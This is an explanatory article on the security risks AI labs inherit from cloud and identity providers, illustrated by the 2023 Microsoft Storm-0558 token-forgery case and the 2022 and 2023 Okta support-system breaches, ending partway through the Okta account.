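# The security risk AI labs inherit from their cloud and identity providers

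## What AI labs rent from cloud and identity providers

Most frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, do most of their computing on machines owned by other companies. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, rents chips from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, rents from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and some smaller firms. The provider runs the software that divides the machines among customers and employs the people who repair them. Many labs also sign their staff in through an outside identity provider, a service that checks who a user is and confirms that identity to other systems. Okta and Microsoft both sell this service.

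This leaves a lab with a security risk that it can't manage in the usual way. The lab can read its own code and correct its own settings, but not the provider's. If the provider's software has a flaw, or a provider employee takes a bribe, the lab may be harmed without having made any mistake, and may learn of the problem only when the provider reports it.

### Weights, tokens, keys and tenants

The most valuable thing a lab keeps on rented machines is its models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts until a model performs well. Anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model. In *CLOAKLM*, a paper on protecting weights on rented chips, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) note that a thief could then adapt the model or sell access to it at almost no extra cost. They argue that weights are more exposed after training than during it. During training, the weights keep changing and stay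 on a few tightly managed clusters. Identical copies of a finished model go to many data centers and stay in the chips' memory for as long as the model serves customers. These copies are unencrypted because the chips have to read the weights at every step of producing an answer. This argument is based on how serving works rather than on known thefts, but people in the field do seem to share the worry. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what mattered most. Hardware that shields weights, code and data while they are in use ranked fourth in importance.

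In security, a token is a piece of data that a system accepts as proof that its holder has already signed in. It is unrelated to the fragments of text that AI engineers also call tokens. When an engineer signs in with a password, and perhaps a tap on a security device, the identity provider issues a token. The engineer's browser then presents the token to each internal system the engineer uses, so the engineer doesn't have to enter the password again.

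Those systems need to tell real tokens from fakes, so the identity provider signs each token with a signing key, a secret that only the provider should hold. The receiving system then checks the signature. Anyone who steals the signing key can make tokens that look valid, potentially for any user, without needing a password. Other keys encrypt data, so a thief who steals a disk can't read it without the right key. Providers offer to store both kinds of key for their customers, often in a hardware security module, a device that uses keys without revealing them.

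A tenant is one of the many customers that share a provider's systems. Competing tenants may have their work on the same server or network switch, and much of a provider's security effort goes into keeping tenants' work separate.

### The layers, from the building up

The lowest layer is the building, with its power, locks and guards. It houses the servers, each of which has firmware, the software built into the hardware, and usually a small separate computer that lets the operator restart the machine or reinstall its software remotely. Physical access to a server can expose the models it runs. Jain and colleagues cite an earlier attack, Hermes, that reconstructed a neural network exactly by recording the traffic between a server's main processor and its AI chip.

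The next layer is the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines and keeps them apart. Each virtual machine looks to its tenant like a complete computer. The hypervisor runs beneath the tenant's operating system, so whoever controls it can read the virtual machine's memory unless special hardware prevents it.

The network has two parts. One connects servers to the internet and to the provider's other services. The other is a much faster private network that links thousands of AI chips so they can work on one model. In both parts, several tenants' traffic may cross the same switches. Storage, the next layer, holds files and disks, including the saved copies of the weights that a server loads when it starts.

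The control plane sits above all of these layers and consists of the provider's management systems, which create, change, copy and delete customers' machines, disks, keys and permissions. When a lab's engineer asks for a thousand more servers, the control plane carries out the request. Its commands take effect at every layer below it. The identity service determines whose requests the control plane accepts. This service may belong to the cloud provider or to another company.

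The software that the lab chooses and runs comes last: the operating system, the chip drivers, the program that loads the model and answers requests, and the lab's own code.

The layers a lab controls depend on what it rents. With virtual machines, the lab controls the operating system and everything above it. With bare metal, the lab gets whole physical servers with no provider hypervisor beneath its operating system. In a third arrangement, the cloud provider sells access to the lab's model through its own platform, as Amazon does with Claude on Bedrock. Platforms differ in how much control the lab keeps. In the fullest version of this arrangement, which the last column of the table describes, the provider loads a copy of the model onto machines that the lab's engineers may be unable to sign in to.

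| Layer | Virtual machines | Bare metal | Provider's model platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, power, guards | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Servers and firmware | Provider | Provider, though a tenant with full rights can reach some firmware | Provider |
| Hypervisor | Provider | None from the provider | Provider, where there is one |
| Network | Provider; lab sets rules for its own part | Provider; lab sets rules for its own part | Provider |
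| Storage | Provider; lab sets permissions | Provider or lab, depending on the contract | Provider |
| Control plane | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Identity service | Cloud provider or another company; lab manages its own accounts | Cloud provider or another company; lab manages its own accounts | Usually the cloud provider's |
| Operating system and drivers | Lab | Lab | Provider |
| Program that serves the model | Lab | Lab | Provider |
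| Weights | Lab, on the provider's hardware | Lab, on the provider's hardware | Lab owns them; provider runs a copy |

Bare metal removes one layer and leaves the rest in place. Jain and colleagues draw much the same boundary for both kinds of rental. The lab runs the software on its machines, while the cloud company owns and operates the servers, the links between chips and the surrounding network. The lab has no way to audit who else can reach any of this.

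Some of those remaining layers are poorly secured, at least at the newer firms. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, tested 25 neoclouds, newer providers that mainly rent out AI chips, for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They found failures in management networks, storage, control planes and network cards, most of them due to old software or wrong settings. They say such failures are why frontier labs insist on bare metal and generally limit the operator to read-only access. That is a reasonable precaution, but a bare-metal customer still uses the provider's network, network cards and often its storage. A modern network card has its own processor and operating system, so wiping a server between customers does not wipe the card. It is much less clear how much of this applies to the hyperscalers, the largest general cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft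 and Google, because they were not the main subject of the tests.

### Who hosts whom in late 2026

Anthropic has published the most about its hosts. In April, Anthropic (2026) named Amazon as its primary cloud provider and training partner, and said that it trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. It reported using over one million Trainium2 chips and signing a new agreement with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. In May, it added all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center of more than 300 megawatts. Customers can also buy Claude through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Foundry, so Anthropic is exposed through the platforms that sell its models as well as the machines it rents.

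In October Anthropic filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. It named Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its three main cloud suppliers and disclosed SpaceX deals worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). An amended filing put its total compute commitments at $895.4 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). These totals deserve some caution because the measures in the original filing overlap, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). That article more usefully compares the $482 million Anthropic spent on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 with the leases, worth about $321.4 billion, that it had signed but that had not begun by the end of June.

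The prospectus also introduced a plan named Anthropic Direct, which Forlini describes as essentially Anthropic setting up its own data centers. However, Anthropic leases the chips, and outside partners obtain the buildings and power and manage the sites. Global Data Center Hub reports that the first site began operating in 2026 and that Anthropic named Fluidstack as a provider of development and operations services. A site dedicated to one customer should reduce the danger from other tenants, but people who work for another company still run the building and perhaps handle the servers.

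OpenAI has made no comparable public filing, and information about its hosts comes mostly from outsiders. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), which tallies signed contracts at face value, puts OpenAI's total at $730.4 billion. About $300 billion of that goes to Oracle and $250 billion to Microsoft's Azure, with Amazon also among the suppliers. Such a tally is better evidence of who the hosts are than of how much OpenAI will eventually pay them. The Oracle sites are still being built, and Oracle announced in November that it had secured the money to build them, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI is also adding smaller hosts. In August it leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus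 from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. In November the neocloud TensorWave agreed to supply 457 megawatts of AMD chips over six years, according to Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*.

Some labs can use their own company's hardware instead of renting. Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, trains and serves its Gemini models mainly on Google's chips in Google's data centers. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's lab, can also use in-house hardware, since its parent SpaceX owns a large stock of Nvidia chips. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes a post in which Musk said that leasing Colossus 1 to Anthropic was acceptable because SpaceXAI had already moved its training to a newer site, Colossus 2. SpaceX therefore now rents computing hardware to a competitor of its own lab. Anthropic's other big compute providers also compete with it, and it warned investors that they might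 learn about its business from hosting it.

Labs rarely announce who runs their staff sign-in, so outsiders can learn much less about their identity systems than about their data centers. Even a lab that owns all its chips could rent its sign-in system from another company.

### What counts as inherited risk

Inherited risk is the chance that a customer will be harmed by a failure in a layer that its provider runs and that the customer can neither inspect nor repair. Many incidents that people call "cloud breaches" don't meet this definition, because either the failure wasn't on the provider's side or the customer could have inspected or repaired the layer that failed.

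Suppose a lab keeps training data in a storage bucket, a kind of online folder. An employee sets the bucket to public by mistake, and a stranger downloads everything in it. The lab did not inherit this risk from its provider. Although the data was on the provider's disks, the provider's software applied the lab's settings correctly, and the lab could have found and fixed the mistake at any time. The lab would have inherited the risk if it had set the bucket to private and the provider's storage had failed to enforce that setting. Nanos and colleagues found storage servers at neoclouds that failed to enforce customers' permissions correctly.

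Whether a software flaw is an inherited risk depends on who runs the software. Suppose a lab serves its model with an open-source program, and someone finds a serious flaw in it. The lab's engineers did not write the program and may never have read most of it, but they can read it and either install a corrected version or write the correction themselves, so the risk is the lab's own. If the provider also uses the program in its control plane, the lab has to wait for the provider to update that copy, so the flaw there is an inherited risk.

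The clearest case is a flaw in how the provider checks tokens. Suppose a cloud service accepts a token it should reject, and an attacker uses it to enter the lab's account. Strong passwords, security devices for everyone and correct permissions don't help, because the attacker never went through the lab's sign-in process. The lab can't read or correct the faulty code, though it might notice odd activity afterwards if the provider gives it the logs.

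Labs vary in how much influence they have over their providers' security. A lab with a contract worth billions can demand outside audit reports or a say in who has access to its machines, while a small start-up generally can't. But an audit report is still someone else's account of the system, and it doesn't let the lab repair anything, so the lab still inherits the risk, even if bargaining has reduced it.

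"Inherited risk" is easy to confuse with "inherited control", which means nearly the opposite. NIST, the US government's standards institute, and FedRAMP, the program through which the US government approves cloud services, use "inherited control" for a safeguard that the provider operates and the customer relies on as part of its own protection. The usual example is the guards and locks at a data center. A customer doesn't need to post its own guard, and can point to the provider's when an assessor asks about physical security. The shared-responsibility model, the providers' standard division of security work, sets out each side's duties. But an inherited control and an inherited risk often have the same source, since a customer that relies on the provider's guard also takes on the risk that the guard lets the wrong person in.

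A lab can audit its own code, using AI or people, but it does not have the code for its provider's hypervisor, control plane or token checks. Even a perfect audit of its own code would miss flaws in those systems, so the provider has to find them, with or without AI.

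## How a stolen signing key opened Microsoft customers' accounts

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government read the email of senior US officials without their passwords. The group had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys and used it to make tokens that Microsoft's mail service accepted. Microsoft called the group Storm-0558 and later renamed it Antique Typhoon.

The fullest account of the case is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of US officials and private security experts, gathered evidence from 20 organizations, including Microsoft and its main competitors. It concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred."

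### What a token contains and what a service checks

Suppose Ana, an engineer at an AI lab, signs in to her work email with her password and security device. The lab's identity provider issues a token, which her browser passes to the mail service.

The token is a short piece of text. It contains a label for the signing key that the provider used, a set of claims (statements about the user and the token) and a signature. A simplified version looks like this:

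| Part of the token | Ana's value | What the mail service should check |
|---|---|---|
| Key label | K7 | K7 is on the identity provider's published list |
| Issuer | The identity provider, on behalf of Ana's lab | The service accepts this issuer, and K7 belongs to it |
| Audience | The mail service | The token is for this service and no other |
| User | Ana's email address | This user has a mailbox here |
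| Expiry | 10:00 | The time has not passed |
| Signature | 65 | The signature fits the rest of the text |

A signing key has a private half, which the provider keeps secret, and a public half, which it publishes. Any service can therefore check a signature, but only the provider can make one. The stolen Microsoft key used a method called RSA, which does this with remainders. Real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, but a toy key could have 3233 and 17 as its public half and 2753 as its private half. To sign Ana's token, the provider first runs the token's text through a hash function, which turns any text into a number, in this example 2790. The provider then raises 2790 to the power 2753, divides by 3233 and keeps the remainder, 65, as the signature. To check the signature, the mail service raises 65 to the power 17, divides by 3233 and gets a remainder of 2790. It then hashes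 the text itself and compares the two numbers. If someone has changed Ana's address to a colleague's, the hash is different and the service rejects the token.

Suppose a thief has the private number. The thief writes a token with Ana's address, the correct issuer and audience, and an expiry time an hour away, then computes the signature on a laptop. The mail service does the same arithmetic as before and gets a match. Every check in the table passes, because the forged token has everything a real one has.

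Ana's password and security device don't stop the thief, who skips the step at which the identity provider asks for them. For the same reason, the provider's sign-in records contain no trace of the forgery. *Compromised Microsoft Key*, by the security company Wiz, explains that attackers can forge tokens offline, so a customer can find the forgeries only in the logs of the application that accepted them.

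### The 2016 key and the missing check

Microsoft runs one sign-in system for personal accounts, such as Outlook.com addresses, and another for organizations, called Entra ID (formerly Azure Active Directory). Each system has its own signing keys, and the stolen key came from the one for personal accounts.

Microsoft had created that key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. Replacing keys regularly, known as rotation, limits how long a thief can use a stolen one. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft had automated rotation for organizations' keys but still rotated consumer keys by hand, and infrequently. In 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to this manual process, it stopped rotating consumer keys. It had no automatic alert for old keys. Wiz identified the key by comparing archived copies of Microsoft's public key list, and found that the key's certificate had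 expired on April 4, 2021. The key stayed on the list for more than two years after that.

Even so, a consumer key should have opened only personal accounts. It opened government mailboxes because of a change Microsoft made in September 2018. Some customers wanted applications that accepted both personal and work accounts, so Microsoft began publishing the public keys for both account systems at one shared web address. Any service that used this address then had to check which system a key belonged to.

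Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why its mail service omitted the issuer check. Microsoft had updated its written instructions for developers but not the ready-made code it gave them for checking tokens. That code verified the signature and left the issuer check to the developer. When the mail team moved to the shared address in 2022, its developers assumed the code performed both checks.

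In the example of Ana's token, the mail service checked that K7 was on the list and that the signature matched, but it didn't check that K7 belonged to the issuer. A forger could therefore use a key meant for Outlook.com users to sign a token for a State Department mailbox.

A further flaw let the group use forged tokens to get real ones from Microsoft and keep renewing its access. TechTarget's *Microsoft still investigating stolen MSA key from email attacks* quotes Microsoft's explanation that one of its interfaces issued a new token to anyone who presented an earlier token from the same interface.

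### What the group read and how the State Department noticed

The group entered mailboxes at 22 organizations, along with 503 related personal accounts, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone and had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. Its victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China. The timing was useful for espionage because Secretary of State Antony Blinken was about to visit Beijing.

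The group opened far fewer accounts than it could have. The stolen key and the missing check let it open essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. Microsoft believes the group chose few targets partly to avoid detection.

The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion. Its security team noticed unusual access to its mail systems on June 15, and the next day received several alerts from a rule it had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi." The rule compared the applications opening mailboxes with those that normally did, using a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium license. The rule had raised false alarms before, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

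Few if any of the other victims had paid for the log. The Commerce Department learned of its breach from Microsoft a week later. Microsoft then turned on the fuller logging, but it had no records of the earlier activity because it hadn't collected them for customers without the license. CRN's *Microsoft Cloud Breach* reported that Microsoft promised in July to give more customers such logs for free.

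The forged tokens also misled investigators. Microsoft at first assumed that the group had stolen passwords or infected devices. On its early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days gathering victims' phones and other devices, which turned out to have nothing to do with the attack. Microsoft did not realize until June 26 that its identity system had never issued the tokens. Because the key was old, Microsoft's own systems no longer signed anything with it, so investigators could search the logs for its signature and know that every token carrying it was forged. Microsoft withdrew the key in the last week of June.

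### Nobody has shown how the key got out

When the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key. Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses and assigned a team to each. They included the possibilities that an insider had copied the key when Microsoft created it and that the group had a quantum computer able to break public-key cryptography.

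Microsoft had meanwhile given the public a much more definite explanation in September 2023. It said that its consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and automatically saved a snapshot of its memory, called a crash dump. Crash dumps should leave out secrets, but a timing error had let the key into this one. Staff then moved the dump from the isolated signing network to a debugging system on the corporate network. The hackers had broken into the account of an engineer with access to that system. Microsoft had no logs of the theft itself, but it called this "the most probable mechanism" and said it had corrected the faults involved. Wiz's *Storm-0558 Update* praised Microsoft's openness but said the explanation "raises as many questions as it answers."

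Soon after publishing this account, Microsoft realized that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It told the Board in November 2023 and the public on March 12, 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked when it would correct the account. Microsoft also corrected its description of the timing error, which had affected whether a crash dump could leave the secure network but not whether it contained the key.

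Microsoft still thought it most likely that staff had mistakenly let the key leave the signing system and that the group had then reached it through the engineer's account. There is good evidence for part of this. The engineer worked for Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft bought in 2020, and Microsoft believes the group had compromised the engineer's device before the purchase. Microsoft then gave the engineer credentials for its corporate network. At some point between April and August 2021, the group used a token stolen from the engineer to enter that network, where it looked for documents about identity systems. But Microsoft has no direct evidence connecting this intrusion to the key, and the Board reports that Microsoft no longer considered the crash-dump explanation more probable than the alternatives.

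Microsoft told the Board that the errors in its September account were "not material." The Board rightly disagreed. Customers who read that account would have thought that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw. If Microsoft doesn't know how the key was stolen, it can't be sure that the same route is closed or that the group didn't take other keys too. The Board did not rule out the theft of other keys.

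### How much else the key could open

Microsoft said in July 2023 that the attack had affected only Outlook.com and Exchange Online. To find out which other applications would have accepted a token signed with the stolen key, Wiz researchers checked the public key lists that Microsoft told developers to use. They found the key on the list for every application that accepted personal Microsoft accounts through version 2.0 of Microsoft's sign-in protocol. These included SharePoint, Teams, OneDrive and other companies' applications with a "Login with Microsoft" button.

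A forger could also pose as a work user in these applications if the developer had not checked that each token's issuer matched the issuer listed beside the key. Microsoft had asked developers to make this comparison but left them to write the check, and Wiz suspected that many had not. Wiz found that applications limited to a single organization's accounts were safe, as were those that used version 1.0 of the protocol. An internal tool that an AI lab had built only for its own staff would therefore probably have been safe from this key, but a public product that accepted Microsoft sign-ins could have been exposed.

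Microsoft told CRN that Wiz had described "hypothetical attack scenarios" and that it had "not observed those outcomes in the wild." According to CRN, a Microsoft spokesperson also told *The Washington Post* that many of the claims were speculative. Wiz, however, had thanked Microsoft's team for helping to check the post's technical accuracy.

The Cyber Safety Review Board later agreed with Wiz that the group could have used the key against other Microsoft applications and against outside ones that relied on Microsoft's sign-in. Nobody has contradicted Microsoft's account of what the group actually did, which is based on extensive log analysis and on tracking the group directly. But Microsoft has much better evidence about its own services than about other companies' applications. According to Wiz, most of those applications kept no record of which key had signed a token, so their owners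 couldn't have recognized a forgery even if they had looked.

### Which safeguards would have stopped the attack

The Board named several ways Microsoft could have prevented or limited the damage. The 2016 key would not have worked in 2023 if Microsoft had kept rotating consumer keys by hand, finished automating the rotation, or set up an alert for old keys and acted on it. If the mail service had made the missing check, the group could have entered personal accounts but not those of the State Department or any other organization. Microsoft might also have caught the forgeries without a customer's help if it had looked for tokens unlike those its own software produced.

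The Board also collected safeguards that at least one major cloud provider already used, including stateful tokens and bound tokens. The provider records a stateful token in a database when issuing it. The service checks for that record before granting access, so a token without one fails even if its signature is valid. A bound token works only for a particular request or session. The tokens in the 2023 attack were bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them.

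| Safeguard | Effect on the attack | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated key storage, such as a hardware security module | Makes it much harder to copy the key | An intruder who controls the signing system may still be able to request signatures |
| Frequent automatic rotation | Makes the 2016 key useless long before 2023 | A thief can use a new key until the next rotation |
| Separate keys for each customer | Limits one stolen key to one customer | The provider has many more keys to manage |
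| One checking library for all services | Lets organizations' mail reject a consumer key, if the library is complete | Personal accounts remain exposed |
| Stateful tokens | Stops a forged token at its first use | Outside services that rely on the provider's sign-in can't use them |
| Bound tokens | Makes it harder to reuse the engineer's token in 2021 | A thief with the signing key could probably forge bound tokens as well |

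Stateful tokens look like the strongest of these defenses against a stolen key, because they work no matter how the thief got the key or how new it is. The case for rotation is a little weaker than the Board suggests, because nobody knows when the group stole the key. If the group had lasting access to the signing system, it could have stolen the replacement too.

Microsoft can look up a stateful token before opening a Microsoft mailbox, but according to the Board, this method doesn't work for a third party's service. An AI lab that uses Microsoft's sign-in for its own internal tools would still be relying on the token's signature alone.

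A shared checking library also needs care, because if it omits a check, every service that uses it has the same flaw. The Board criticized Microsoft for using many different libraries, which made errors more likely and repairs slower. But the mail team's mistake came from trusting a library that Microsoft had supplied.

The Board found that other large providers had already changed their designs, largely in response to Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies. Google has linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind Aurora. After the campaign, Google rebuilt its identity system to use stateful tokens wherever possible. It also automated key rotation where it could and shortened the life of tokens that had no database record. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), a customer's software signs each request separately with a narrowly limited key.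 The signature authorizes only that one action, so an attacker has no general-purpose token to steal. Oracle gives each customer its own pair of keys and requires a signature on every request.

The Board learned most of this from meetings with the companies and did not test their systems. The comparison is also slightly unfair to Microsoft, because the AWS and Oracle methods cover requests to their cloud services, while the stolen Microsoft key signed people in to email. A lab could rent its machines from AWS and still sign its engineers in through Microsoft, and AWS's method of signing requests wouldn't protect it from a forged Microsoft sign-in. Still, the Board had a strong basis for saying that better designs were practical, because each was already in use.

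### What Microsoft has changed since

In November 2023 Microsoft announced the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security program. By the time the program's first progress report came out in September 2024, Microsoft was creating, storing and automatically rotating the signing keys for both its sign-in systems in hardware security modules, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*. These changes directly address two of the main failures of 2023, the stopped key rotation and the weak key storage.

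Microsoft's next step was to protect the machines that do the signing. In its April 2025 progress report, *Securing our future*, the company said it had moved consumer signing to confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts, and was moving Entra ID's signing to them too. In November, it reported that the second move was about 95% complete.

Microsoft has also made its token checks more uniform. Its standard libraries checked 73% of the tokens that Entra ID issued for Microsoft's own applications in September 2024, 90% in April 2025 and more than 94% in November 2025. This figure is the most relevant to the mail flaw, and it has improved substantially. But it measures the share of tokens, so the remaining 6% or less could be spread across many little-used applications with their own faulty checks. It also excludes applications that customers build. In 2025 a researcher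 found another serious flaw in Microsoft's token checks, which affected the "actor tokens" that its services use among themselves.

Progress on the strongest safeguard is harder to judge. Microsoft's November 2025 summary gives no percentage for stateful checking, only "high coverage for critical tokens," and reports that the work to split up keys so that each one opens less covers "many key types." Microsoft may also mean something weaker by stateful checking than the Board did. The Stack's *Microsoft starts rotating keys again, continues sweeping security overhaul* quotes the company as expanding "asynchronous validation" to detect forged tokens. Asynchronous checks normally run alongside the request or after it, so they would raise an alarm about a forged token, perhaps quickly, but the Board wanted a lookup before the account opens.

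The most prominent numbers in these reports are about employee sign-ins and security staffing. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), the November edition, reported that 99.6% of employees and devices used phishing-resistant sign-in methods, and that the equivalent of 35,000 engineers were working full time on security. In July 2026, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) put the sign-in figure at 99.97%. Phishing-resistant sign-in should help prevent intrusions into Microsoft's own network, perhaps including the kind it suspects came before the key theft, but it does not stop someone who already has a signing key. The July figure of 98.7% for "cross-boundary credential isolation" is more relevant, because this isolation is part of an effort to remove secrets that would let an intruder in one environment create tokens for another.

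Microsoft counted five of the program's 28 objectives as nearing completion in April 2025. Its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says that three have reached their target, three are nearing completion and twelve have made significant progress. Most of the objectives are still unfinished nearly three years after the program began, though this isn't necessarily a bad result, because security work on this scale is slow.

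All these figures come from Microsoft, which says its metrics go through "serious validation and verification before publication," but customers can't repeat the measurements. The Board had recommended that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, check each year which of these safeguards the major providers used and publish the results. That would give a lab more evidence than a provider's own percentages.

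The bigger gap is that the original theft remains unexplained. In April 2025 Microsoft still described its improvements as a defense against methods "that we suspect the actor used." Hardware storage and encrypted memory would close many possible routes, including the crash dump, so the changes are probably worthwhile however the group stole the key. But nobody can confirm that Microsoft has closed the route the group took without knowing what it was.

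### Forging tokens without stealing a key

All of these defenses depend on an attacker being unable to work out a private key from the public one. Working it out is easy for the toy key above. Its public number, 3233, is 61 times 53, and anyone who knows those two factors can calculate the private number, 2753, in a few steps. RSA is secure only if nobody can find the factors of a real key's much larger number in a practical amount of time. Other signature methods rely on different problems that mathematicians believe are hard.

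On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have existed for as long as the cryptographic methods have. The companies reported them to the US government and are withholding how they found them. They say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

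The statement doesn't specify an algorithm, whether the weaknesses affect signatures, or whether they allow a complete break or only make an attack somewhat easier. It therefore isn't evidence that anyone can forge a Microsoft or Okta token today.

If someone found a practical way to break a signature method that identity providers use, the 2023 attack would become much easier to repeat. Providers publish their public keys, so an attacker could calculate the private key from the public one without entering the provider's network. Hardware security modules would not help, because the attacker would not need to extract the key from them. Rotating keys would help only if the calculation took longer than each key stayed valid. Stateful tokens would still protect at least the provider's own services, because a forged token would have no record in the database.

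The lasting fix is to replace the signature method, which only the identity provider can do for sign-in tokens. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, and their most critical systems sooner. In July 2026, before the announcement, Microsoft set a 2029 target for its critical products and services. It may well bring that date forward, but if it doesn't, a lab that finishes its own move on time could spend another two years accepting sign-in tokens that its provider signs with the older methods.

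## How Okta's support systems exposed its customers

Okta sells sign-in services to more than 18,000 organizations. In January 2022 and again in autumn 2023, intruders reached some of these customers through the people and systems that handle Okta's support requests. Unlike Storm-0558 at Microsoft, these intruders did not obtain a signing key, and Okta says they never broke into the production service that signs in customers' employees.

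### What a stolen session gives a thief

After Ana signs in, her browser keeps a session token, usually in a small file called a cookie. A thief who copies the token can generally use it from another computer without her password or security device, because Ana has already supplied both.

Stealing a session token gives an attacker much less access than stealing a signing key, which can open any user's account. A session token carries only one person's permissions and stops working when the session expires or someone ends it. In one respect, though, a stolen session is harder to stop. A stateful check, which looks up each token in a database, would have caught the forged Microsoft tokens, but it accepts a stolen session token because the provider issued it and has a matching record.

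The damage depends on whose session the thief steals. If Ana administers her lab's Okta account, the thief can try to keep access after her session ends by creating a new user or adding another way to sign in.

To diagnose faults, Okta's support staff often ask a customer for a HAR file, a recording of the traffic between a browser and a website, which can include a live session token. Okta stores these files in a support system that is separate from the production service. When the company announced the 2023 breach, its chief security officer, Bradbury, stressed this separation in *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System*. The separation gave little protection to a customer whose administrator's token was in one of the files, because the token worked on the production service.

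### A contractor's computer in January 2022

Okta hired some of its support engineers through an outsourcing company, Sitel. These engineers used an internal Okta tool called SuperUser to perform basic tasks in customers' accounts. According to Okta's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the January 2022 Compromise* (2022), an engineer could start a password reset for a customer's employee but couldn't choose the new password. An intruder with the same access would therefore also have needed the employee's email account to sign in. Support engineers also couldn't create users or download customer databases.

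On January 20, Okta's security team received an alert that someone had added a password to a Sitel engineer's Okta account from a new location. The engineer didn't approve the sign-in request that followed, so the attempt failed, and Okta suspended the account 70 minutes after the alert. But the intruder also had remote control of a Sitel engineer's computer that was already signed in to Okta. In March, Okta (2022) compared this to a stranger sitting down at a laptop left open in a coffee shop.

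Okta's customers heard nothing for two months. Sitel hired a forensic firm, which finished its investigation on February 28 and dated its report March 10. Okta received a summary on March 17 and later conceded that it hadn't acted on it quickly. On March 22, the hacking group Lapsus$ posted screenshots from the engineer's computer, and Okta received the full report about nine hours later. Okta began telling customers that day. It has admitted that it "made an error" in not telling them in January and that it should have pressed Sitel harder for information. The customers were even less able to press Sitel, because they had no contract with it and many had probably never heard of it.

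Okta first said that the intrusion might have affected up to 366 customers, about 2.5% of the total. It reached this figure by reviewing more than 125,000 log entries and counting every customer whose account any Sitel employee had opened during the five days the intruder was in Sitel's network. Most of that activity was presumably ordinary support work. In April, Okta (2022) published the conclusions of a second forensic firm, which found that the intruder had controlled one computer for 25 minutes and opened two customers' accounts. The intruder had failed to change any settings or reset any passwords.

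The two figures are consistent because 366 was a worst case. Still, Okta chose and paid the second firm, and customers had to rely on that firm's findings and the logs Okta gave them. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that uses Okta, credited its hardware security keys with stopping this attack, but the forensic findings suggest that the attack may never have tested them.

Okta ended its contract with Sitel. It also promised to manage all devices that outside support workers use, to limit what support engineers can view, and to show customers more clearly when someone uses the support tool in their accounts.

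### A work password in a personal Google account

These changes probably wouldn't have prevented the 2023 breach, which began with one of Okta's own employees. According to the company's account in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023), the employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in Chrome on an Okta-managed laptop. The username and password of a service account, an account meant for software rather than a person, ended up in the employee's personal Google account. Okta thinks an intruder most likely got them by breaking into that Google account or a personal device, but doesn't claim to have proof.

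The service account could view and update support cases. Between September 28 and October 17, the intruder used it to reach files belonging to 134 customers, less than 1% of Okta's customers. Some were HAR files containing working session tokens, which the intruder used to take over sessions at five customers. Three of the five, Cloudflare and the security companies 1Password and BeyondTrust, published their own reports on the incident.

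| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| September 28 | The intruder enters Okta's support system |
| September 29 | 1Password reports suspicious activity to Okta |
| October 2 | BeyondTrust stops an attack and reports it to Okta |
| October 12 | A third customer reports suspicious activity |
| October 13 | BeyondTrust gives Okta an internet address that the attacker used |
| October 16 | Okta uses the address to identify the service account |
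| October 17 | Okta disables the account and cancels the tokens in the files it knows the intruder took |
| October 18 | Cloudflare detects an attack; Okta warns another customer |
| October 19 | Okta finds more stolen files, cancels their tokens and alerts its customers |

### Why Okta took so long to find the intruder

At least four of the five customers noticed the attack themselves. Okta responded to the early reports and met 1Password on four consecutive days, but it suspected that malware or a phishing message had hit 1Password. According to Computer Weekly, 1Password also misidentified the cause at first, thinking someone had got into the employee's laptop over hotel Wi-Fi.

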